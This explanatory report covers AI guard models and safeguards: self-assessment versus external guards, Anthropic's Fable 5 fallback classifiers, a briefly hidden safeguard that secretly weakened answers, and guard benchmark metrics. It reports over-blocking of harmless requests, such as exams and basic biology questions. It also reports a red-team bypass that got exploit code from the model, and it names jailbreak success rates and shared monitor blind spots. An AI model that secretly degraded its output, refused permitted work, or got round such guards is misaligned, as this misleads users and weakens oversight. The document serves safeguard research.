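Self-assessment largely solves the problem of a small guard judging a large model's replies. When Claude judges its own reply, it has the whole conversation, and if it knew what a "haircut" is in finance when it wrote the reply, it still knows when it judges it. The judge also improves whenever the generating model does, whereas a company has to update a separate guard.

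Answering a request and classifying it are different tasks, so a model may answer a request that it would call harmful if asked. The researchers' post on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a lack of "metacognitive coherence" in frontier models and suggests that simple additions around the model could make detection considerably more robust. Self-assessment, in which a model is asked about a reply it has just given, is one such addition. Because each assessment also records whether Claude refused, Anthropic can search for conversations in which Claude answered and then judged the request harmful.

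The main objection to having a model judge its own conversation is that whatever misled the model is still in that conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small external guard reasons less well, but the prompt that persuaded the generating model to cooperate wasn't necessarily written to fool the guard. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-assessment, for subtle misuse, and fixed controls that a model can't bypass by argument.

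An external guard usually reads the attacker's words too, so it isn't completely isolated. But it has different weights from the generating model and usually different training, so an attacker has to find something that works on both.

Anthropic's security tests seem to favor the separate guard. According to Prothom Alo, which cites India Today, attackers succeeded 79% of the time with no safeguard, 54% with self-assessment alone and 25% with a dedicated safeguard that could block in real time. Self-assessment can't stop a reply, so the test presumably counted an attack as failed once the system flagged it.

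The two safeguards differ in more than one way, so the gap between 54% and 25% doesn't measure the value of independence. The dedicated safeguard is a separate system, but it also acts during the attack, while self-assessment happens only after a reply. A fairer test would let both safeguards block, or neither, and set them to the same false positive rate.

A judge from the same model family as the generator may also favor that family's output. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favoritism. Anthropic built the second stage of its constitutional classifiers from Haiku 4.5, though fine-tuning may have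 changed that tendency.

This result is some evidence against bias toward a name, but the two models may still share blind spots. If both learned from similar data that a certain kind of fraud is ordinary business advice, they will agree about it however impartial they are. With the constitutional classifiers, two external classifiers ranked attacks more alike than a probe and an external classifier did, which is some evidence of shared blind spots. Agreement between related models is therefore weaker evidence that a reply is acceptable than agreement between unrelated ones.

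### Finding out which side is right

Having people review the disputed cases can show whether the guard or the generating model was wrong, which a count of disagreements can't. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) uses this kind of review to compare two automatic methods of identifying refusals, a search for typical phrases and a trained classifier. It applies both to the same replies and has people review a limited number of the cases in which they disagree. The same approach would work for a guard and a generating model, ideally with reviewers who don't know which system gave which verdict.

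McNemar's test, which that study uses for its paired results, can then show whether a difference is likely to be chance. If reviewers side with the guard in b cases and the model in c cases, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose the guard was right in 120 disagreements and the model in 80. The squared difference divided by the total is 40² / 200 = 8. If the two were equally likely to be right, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so the guard's lead is probably not due to chance. The developer still might not want to follow the guard every time, because the model's 80 correct verdicts might all involve one subject, such as medicine. The developer could change the guard's policy or threshold for that subject.

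Reviewers also need a sample of the cases where the systems agreed, because otherwise they will never see the errors that the two share. Automatic labeling can hide difficult cases in a similar way. ExpGuard's developers had three language models from different companies assign each example to a category, and kept it only if at least two chose the same one. This removed 4.8% of the specialized examples, including any that all three models labeled harmful but put in different categories. The remaining data are cleaner but include fewer cases on which competent judges disagree.

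For some requests, even careful reviewers can't tell from the text whether a refusal is a mistake. Campbell could count every refusal in the student competition as a mistake because the setting established that the users were authorized. If anonymous users had sent the same messages, reviewers would have had to guess, as the model did.

The dispute in the self-harm case is over the rule, so more facts about the user wouldn't settle it. Reviewers who applied Meta's policy would agree with the guard, while those who cared mainly about whether the reply was supportive might agree with the model. It would help to know whether people in distress are more likely to seek help when a supportive reply includes a link. Finding out would require a study of what users do afterward, not just a comparison of the two systems' verdicts.

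## What happens to the user when the guard overrules the model?

When a guard flags an exchange, the company running it can block the reply, send the request to a weaker model, make the reply worse without telling the user, warn the generating model and let it answer, or only record the exchange for review. The guard may flag a question by mistake, for example when a microbiology student revising for an exam asks how a virus assembles its outer shell.

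| Response | What the student gets | Does the student know? | If the request had been dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | No answer | Usually | The user gets nothing |
| Fallback | An answer from a less capable model | Yes, if the company labels it | The user gets only what the weaker model can offer |
| Silent weakening | A worse answer | No | The user gets poor help and may not notice |
| Advice | An answer from the same model, which has read the guard's warning | Not necessarily | The outcome depends on the generating model |
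| Logging | The full answer | No | The user gets full help, and reviewers may act later |

Anthropic has used or announced every one of these except advice for a single model, Claude Fable 5.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model belongs to the company's Mythos class, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Since April, Anthropic had offered the first Mythos model only to a small group of security teams and operators of critical software. Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone by adding new classifiers in three areas:

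- cybersecurity, covering offensive tasks in general as well as the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw)
- biology and chemistry, where most requests triggered a fallback
- distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs.

When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

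On the same day, Anthropic released the same underlying model without the cybersecurity guards, as Claude Mythos 5, to the group that already had the earlier Mythos model. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity guards but without the biology and chemistry ones. The products therefore differ mainly in their guards.

Falling back to a weaker model protects against misuse because that model lacks the abilities that worry the company. If Opus 4.8 answers a dangerous request, the user gets no more help than they could already get from a model on sale. Opus 4.8 also has its own guards.

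Fallback also affects how readily a guard should flag. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the guard should flag any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a decent answer from Opus makes a false positive only a fifth as bad, the threshold drops to 0.02%. The lower threshold justifies more flags, so a guard with a fallback may interrupt people in the affected fields more often than one that can only block.

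When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, the conversation switches to Opus, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, at which point the original request may trigger the classifiers again. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

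Developers who use the API get no answer to a blocked request unless they set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output appears, to make coordinated attacks on the guards more expensive. It charges only for blocks in the categories with the fewest false positives, so cybersecurity blocks are exempt.

### The safety margin

Some of the false positives from Fable 5's classifiers were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into harmless ones, ambiguous ones such as looking for vulnerabilities, and clearly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers block the ambiguous and harmful requests, plus some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

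With this margin, the classifier should still block a dangerous request even if it slightly underestimates the danger. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behavior. If the margin is wide, a weak jailbreak gets the attacker only a reply that was probably harmless.

There was also a commercial reason for the broad blocking. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This let users in other fields, such as programmers and lawyers, have the model sooner, although biologists mostly got Opus instead.

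The main problem with the margin is that its burden falls on a few groups, including people who would use the model to protect others. The guard is triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but a vaccine researcher might trigger it with nearly every question. The margin could also catch very basic questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch led to a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

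A better classifier could let the protein question through, but some research requests would still be hard to judge. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with that work could look much like a request for help with a poison, and someone with bad intentions would try to make a poison request look like drug research.

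For the margin to work as a buffer, the company must also be able to tolerate some intrusions into it. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. It therefore considered the intrusion minor.

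Although Anthropic said the gap had given attackers nothing new, it fixed the problem after the report had led the US government to place export controls on the model. The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic says it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so users lost some legitimate help.

### How much of Fable 5 did testers reach?

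Organizations that test AI models had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 counted as an answer from Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. The testing company Vals AI scored the model both ways:

| Test | Opus's fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
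| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but the science score fell by 37.6 points, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. If the two science scores come from the same run, those 37.6 points are the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus then got right, so the guard must have stopped at least 37.6% of the science questions.

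These are exam questions, so blocking them almost certainly prevented no harm. But Anthropic had chosen to divert most requests about biology and chemistry, so many of the blocks were probably intended. The lower score is also the realistic one for a developer who hasn't set up the fallback.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that a model carries out on its own, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and Opus took over, sometimes partway through a task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus took over. Opus working alone passed 15.8%. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't reliably show how much the fallback lowered the pass rate, because the tasks Opus took over may have been harder to begin with.

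Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. With the fallback answers counted, Fable 5 still came first with a score of 64.9, 3.5% above Opus 4.8.

Software can easily fail to detect a switch between models that is obvious to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a tester who collected only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with work by Opus.

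Anthropic faced the same scoring choice when it released an updated model, Fable 5.1, in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* gives a zero to tasks the guards interrupted on one computer-use test, but counts Opus's answers on most other tests. Anthropic says the guards probably lowered the Fable scores.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's system card described safeguards that the launch announcement didn't mention. They covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a model across many machines. For these requests, Fable 5 would give a less effective answer rather than fall back to Opus, and the user wouldn't be told.

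According to the system card passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic could modify the prompt before the model read it. It could also use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to push its replies in a particular direction, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to change the model's behavior.

Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critical article from Interconnects, quotes this explanation. The company's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect people willing to break the terms. There is also a practical argument for secrecy. An attacker who sees a block knows the attempt failed and can keep rewording the request until it passes. A hidden safeguard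 doesn't give this feedback, so it can be narrower.

Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect only 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations produced 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to up to 30% of their requests. They could easily have produced more, which would make that share lower. Still, an average over all users is again a poor measure of the effect on the people affected.

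The policy drew immediate protest. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is misaligned. Other critics worried that academic researchers might unknowingly benchmark a weakened model. Fortune (2026) describes a more basic complaint, that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't.

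The benchmarking objection is hard to answer. A tester who can see the blocks can at least report two scores, as Vals AI did, but one who can't see them publishes a single wrong score. Secrecy also casts doubt on replies that the safeguard didn't change, because a user who gets bad advice about training a model can't tell whether the mistake was deliberate.

Anthropic gave way late on June 10 and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as the others did. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize," the company told WIRED (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Anthropic has kept it, and the help page still lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that trigger a fallback.

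### Advising the generating model

A guard can also modify a prompt to get the user a better answer. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) propose a guard that never blocks in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. They argue that a blocking guard can override the policy the generating model was built to follow. For example, a strict guard might stop a creative-writing assistant from answering requests that the assistant's developer allows.

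Their guard, GuardAdvisor, reads the prompt and produces a label and a short explanation. The label can be harmful, harmless, or harmless with a concern about honesty or robustness. An honesty concern arises when the model might pretend to know or do something it can't, such as look up live weather. A robustness concern means that typos or other noise might confuse it. If the label is plain "harmless", the prompt goes to the generating model unchanged. Otherwise, the system puts the guard's advice in front of it:

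x̃ = [label; explanation] ∥ x

y = f(x̃)

Here x is the user's prompt, ∥ means joining two texts, f is the generating model and y is its reply.

To train GuardAdvisor, Huang and colleagues combined more than 55 public datasets into about 208,000 examples and had a language model write the explanations. Training the guard to imitate these examples made it overcautious. It labeled 97.8% of harmful test prompts correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which another model rewarded an answer only if the label was right and the explanation agreed with it. Under a simpler reward based on matching keywords, the guard could earn credit for labeling a prompt harmful while explaining why it was harmless.

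After this stage, with more varied and better balanced data, the guard compared with others as follows:

| Guard | Harmless prompts judged correctly | Harmful prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.4% | 94.2% |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to act as an advisor | 95.4% | 87.4% |
| GuardAdvisor | 95.1% | 86.0% |

GuardAdvisor raises few false alarms but misses about 14% of harmful prompts, more than the other dedicated guards do. Its training and test data came partly from the same collections, which probably improved its test results.

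Huang and colleagues next tested whether the advice improved replies from GPT-4o-mini. On prompts with honesty concerns, replies written with GuardAdvisor's advice won 68.8% of comparisons against replies written without it and lost 28.0%. On prompts with robustness concerns, they won 63.1% and lost 34.3%. The rest were ties. But advice from GPT-4o made replies to the robustness prompts worse, and they won only 39.5% of comparisons and lost 59.1%.

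All of these prompts were harmless, so the results don't show what happens when the guard warns about a dangerous request. The main experiments also don't measure unnecessary refusals, which the method is supposed to reduce. The evidence that it reduces them is two worked examples, one about romantic fiction and one about reproductive health.

Advice works only if the generating model follows it, so the lack of a test on dangerous requests is a serious gap. A user who has gotten the model to act against its safety training may also be able to get it to disregard the guard's warning, whereas a block works regardless of what the model does. Advice therefore seems better suited to requests where a bad reply would be embarrassing or misleading than to requests about weapons.

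The extra delay was small, at 2% to 3% when one prompt in a thousand was harmful and 8% to 10% when one in ten was. But the system also gives advice on harmless prompts that raise honesty or robustness concerns, so a service whose users make a lot of typos could see a longer delay than this.

### Recording without intervening

When Claude's self-assessment flags a conversation, the user still gets the full answer, but a person may look at the conversation later. A false positive may therefore let a stranger read a private conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that the assessments have helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers, so a conversation recorded today can affect what the guards block later.

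Some misuse can be detected only in stored traffic, for example when someone splits a forbidden task into many innocent-looking requests. Anthropic therefore required all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, to be kept for 30 days. It said it would use the data only for safety, including finding false positives, and would log every time a person looked at it.

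Some users wouldn't accept Anthropic keeping a copy of what they submit. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a different arrangement for large customers. The customer stores the data on its own cloud systems, and by default its own staff do any human review. This keeps the conversations from Anthropic, but an employer may read an employee's flagged conversation.

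### Fewer interruptions since June

Anthropic has loosened Fable's guards several times since it redeployed the model.

| 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, with new cybersecurity guards | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) |

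For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students with biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which is now the newer Opus 5. The student's question about viral shells could be answered by either model.

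The size of the drop suggests that most of the original biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic no longer thinks it needs to divert. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), but it doesn't say how many the classifier misses. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

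In cybersecurity, part of the drop came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities but still may not develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic trained a classifier to stop it that month, then permitted it three months later.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the November figures and Anthropic's statement that the guards are as robust as before. If the successive reductions compound, biology fallbacks would be at 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, of their launch level. The real figure may be quite different, since Anthropic measured the changes on different models and possibly on a different mix of users.

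### Can a user appeal?

A user who thinks the guard made a mistake can edit the message and try again, send it to a weaker model, or report the problem with a feedback button. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow what the guards block, but it doesn't promise the user a decision on the individual request.

Users can instead apply for an exemption in advance. Anthropic runs one verification program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, which it developed with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 to scan their own code without joining the cybersecurity program, and Anthropic says projects applying for its rare-disease research grants may qualify for an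 exemption from the biology classifiers.

Verification provides information that a guard can't get from a conversation. The students in Campbell's study of a cyberdefense competition told the models that they were defenders, but the models had no way to check. A verification program can check once and then apply looser guards to everything the user does. But it favors people backed by an institution. A hospital laboratory can document its work far more easily than a self-taught security researcher, who may have equally good reasons for asking. An approved account also becomes more valuable to steal.

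Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed scale measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and how easily others could find and use it, but doesn't count the legitimate requests a company blocks when it fixes the jailbreak.

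## What do test scores for guard models show?

A guard's test score measures how often its verdicts match the labels on a fixed set of examples. The score is useful for comparing guards on those examples, but it's a much weaker guide to how well a guard will work in real use, because it depends heavily on whose policy the labels follow and how many of the examples are harmful.

### How a benchmark is built

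A guard benchmark is a set of items, usually prompts or exchanges, each with a label. The labels follow a policy and may come from paid annotators, volunteers, specialists or other language models. The guard often doesn't receive that policy. Wróbel and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers run each guard with its own taxonomy, reduce the result to "safe" or "unsafe", and compare it with the benchmark's labels.

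A guard model can lose points on a benchmark for correctly following its own policy. Bielik Guard's taxonomy has a category for vulgar language, and Llama Guard 3's doesn't. Suppose a benchmark built on Bielik Guard's taxonomy labels 100 items harmful, 30 of them only for vulgar language. A guard that applied Llama Guard 3's policy perfectly would pass those 30, so its recall would be 0.70 and its F1 0.82.

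A guard model's score can vary widely from one benchmark to another. *ExpGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 98.9% on prompts from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, and 53.7% on ToxicChat. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 79.0% on OpenAI's own dataset and 9.6% on HarmBench.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabeled 32,460 items from nine datasets under a single policy with 15 harm categories. They tested eight guards before and after training them on part of the relabeled data. F1 scores ranged from 25.2% to 80.2% before training. Afterward, all eight guards scored between 89.8% and 91.4%, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters. Most of the original differences therefore came from how well each guard matched the new labels, and training could correct a poor match.

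The improvement didn't carry over well to unfamiliar material. Mo and colleagues kept two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's, out of the training. On these, the four trained guards they tested had F1 scores between 36.9% and 66.1%. The two Qwen guards, which had led the four on the familiar datasets, came last. The policy can't explain the drop because it was the same, but the text was different, and F1 also tends to fall when fewer items are harmful. The four guards' accuracy was still 81% to 85%.

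### Why a high F1 can hide thousands of false alarms

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and a guard catches 95% of the harmful ones. A million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the guard would catch 95. The table shows the results at two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 95 | 95 |
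| Harmless conversations flagged | About 500 | About 10,000 |
| Precision | 16% | 0.9% |
| F1 on this traffic | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| F1 on a test set that is half harmful | 0.974 | 0.969 |

The two guards look almost identical on the balanced test set, but one of them raises 20 times as many false alarms in service. The difference is hard to see on the balanced set because that set has equal numbers of harmless and harmful items, while the traffic has 9,999 harmless items for every harmful one.

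A developer who knows roughly how common harmful messages are can correct for this. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring models, uses this formula to calculate precision at a chosen base rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of harmful messages, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. F is hard to measure accurately because many benchmarks have too few harmless items. If a guard flags none of 1,000 harmless items, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, six times the lower rate in the table.

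Testers can also fix the false positive rate at a very low level and report what share of harmful content the guard catches. This can change which guard looks better. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a model reason before its verdict improved accuracy overall but could reduce recall at very low false positive rates.

Wróbel and colleagues tested guards on more realistic data: 3,000 random prompts that people sent to Polish language models. Annotators judged the flagged prompts under each guard's own policy, so the guards didn't lose points for a policy mismatch. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

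| Guard | Prompts flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, smaller version | 85 | 66 | 77.65% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.62% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.36% |

The comparison favors Bielik Guard, since Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Polish. The annotators also skipped prompts that no guard had flagged, so the test can't measure how much harmful content each guard missed. But a developer of a Polish chatbot would learn more from this table than from Llama Guard 3's F1 of 0.939 on Meta's English test.

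Bielik Guard's developers also found that the same change can raise a guard's score on one test and lower it on another. They recalibrated the threshold for crime because the guard was flagging the subject too readily. On the Polish users' prompts, the smaller version's precision rose from 67% to 78%. On a set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, its F1 fell from 0.817 to 0.712. Judged only by the toxic prompts, the old threshold would seem better, though it wrongly flagged about twice as many ordinary prompts.

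### Specialist fields, agents and other languages

*ExpGuard* includes a test set of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. The table compares F1 scores for prompts on this set with the average on six public test sets. ShieldGemma is Google's guard model.

| Guard | Six public test sets | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9% | 71.1% |
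| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4% | 17.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 36.7% | 0.5% |

General guards had mixed results in specialist fields, although *ExpGuard* argues that they often fall short there. WildGuard did as well on specialist prompts as on general ones. Llama Guard 3 did worse on specialist prompts but better on specialist replies, where it scored 84.2%, compared with an average of 66.8% on the public sets. OpenAI's tool probably scored near zero mainly because its categories have little to do with misleading accounts or bad medical advice.

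Training on specialist material helped ExpGuard, at least on a test made in much the same way as that material. When its developers removed the material from the training data, ExpGuard's score on the specialist prompts fell to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's.

Guards trained on chat do much worse on records of AI agents' actions than on chat prompts. Pham and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on four sets of chat prompts, where its F1 was between 75% and 85%. On ATBench, which consists of long records of agents using tools, it scored 9.8% and Llama Guard 3 scored 7.3%. AgentDoG, a guard designed for such records, scored 71.1%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 scored 66.5%.

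This may be partly another policy mismatch. Mo and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. The record doesn't have to contain anything hateful, violent or sexual, so a chat guard could pass it and still follow its policy. But unfamiliar formats matter too. When Pham and colleagues trained the small Qwen guard on multiple formats, its score on ATBench rose from 9.8% to 66.4%.

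Language makes a large difference too. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which introduces a competing guard, gives these F1 scores on the multilingual test set RTP-LX:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9% | 80.6% | 41.5% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 92.1% | 90.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 47.4% | 50.7% | 46.6% |

WildGuard scores slightly higher than Qwen3Guard on an English test but is nearly useless in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 is the most consistent of the three across languages, but only because it does badly in all of them. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, warns that high scores in English don't carry over to languages with less training data.

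Some multilingual tests measure whether a guard catches harmful text but not whether it wrongly flags harmless text. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 harmful items and no harmless ones, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. According to *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025), the smallest Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 99.0% in English and 75.8% in Bengali on this test. Because every flag on the test is correct, those scores mean the model caught 98 of the 100 items in English and 61 in Bengali. The test could not have shown that HaloGuard at first tended to flag harmless Chinese text.

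### Is a score of 0.9 right nine times in ten?

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Calibration matters when a system blocks confident cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to a person. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) defines as

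ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

To calculate a guard model's expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort its verdicts into groups with similar confidence. They find the gap between each group's accuracy and its average confidence, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a guard makes 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and also gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

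A good F1 doesn't imply good calibration. AgentDoG had the highest F1 on ATBench in Pham and colleagues' tests, but its ECE there was 33.6 points. The smallest Qwen3Guard's confidence was off by 2 to 9 points on chat tests and by 49 points on ATBench, so it was little help in detecting the model's failures there. Pham and colleagues also trained their own guard with and without a penalty for poor calibration. Removing the penalty barely changed its F1 on ATBench (from 66.4% to 66.0%) but raised its ECE from 7.9 to 26.4 points.

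A guard model's harm scores can be perfectly calibrated on a balanced test and still be far too high in service. Suppose that half the conversations in a test set are harmful, and that nine in ten of those with a harm score of 0.9 are harmful. A harmful conversation is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful in service, the odds that a conversation with this score is harmful are 9 to 9,999, a probability of less than 0.1%. A developer has to recalibrate the guard on data with a realistic share of harmful conversations before treating its score as a probability.

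### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

To test for over-blocking, researchers use harmless prompts that a guard might wrongly flag. XSTest, a widely used test of this kind, has 250 of them, including some that ask how to "kill" a computer process or avoid "bombing" an exam. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes Arbiter, a guard that wrongly flagged 12 of these prompts (4.80%). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a rate of 4.00%, which is two fewer prompts, as an improvement on Arbiter.

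The share of harmless prompts that get blocked depends strongly on which prompts are tested. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary instructions (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, another over-blocking test (2.2%). *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones and counted every prompt that didn't get an answer, whichever system was responsible. The generating model alone refused 8%, and 26% went unanswered when a guard model was added. With so few prompts, the true figure for the two together could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 35%, but even 18% would be a large share of harmless prompts to leave unanswered.

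Over-blocking tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so their scores don't predict how often a guard will interrupt ordinary users. In *PGuard* (2026), several versions of a guard wrongly flagged an average of 6% to 15% of prompts on two of these tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, but 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text prompts from real traffic. Even the lowest of these rates would mean 37,000 interruptions per million harmless prompts.

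A guard can be strict on one test and lenient on another. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards on prompts, replies and the reasoning that models write before replying. ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. But the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an F1 of only 2.4% on *ExpGuard*'s finance prompts, so it almost certainly missed nearly all the harmful ones. A business that chose ShieldGemma for its strictness on *TRACE* would get very little protection against financial fraud.

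### The same request in another dialect

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested this with filters that check prompts for image generators. GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 4,616 Standard American English prompts, about half of them harmful, in five other varieties of English. Because the content stayed the same, any change in the verdicts should come from the wording.

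One open-source filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% of the same prompts in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by about half for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool missed more harmful prompts in some dialects. It caught 30.0% of them in Standard American English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

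Kim and colleagues tested whether NSFW-T was simply reacting to unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until a language encoder placed them as far from the originals as it placed the dialect versions. The effects of the typos and the dialects differed by up to 28 percentage points. Retraining the filter on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the bias, which suggests that the bias came from the training data.

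A language model, rather than people who speak each dialect, rewrote the prompts. Kim and colleagues translated them back into standard English and found that the meaning had barely changed, but this doesn't show that the dialects were realistic. The study also tested image filters, and chatbot guards may behave differently.

A benchmark can have the same bias as the guards it tests. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found in 2019 that hate-speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. When annotators learned which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were less likely to label it offensive. If a test set's labels have this bias, a guard that shares the bias scores higher than one that doesn't.

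### How reliable are the labels?

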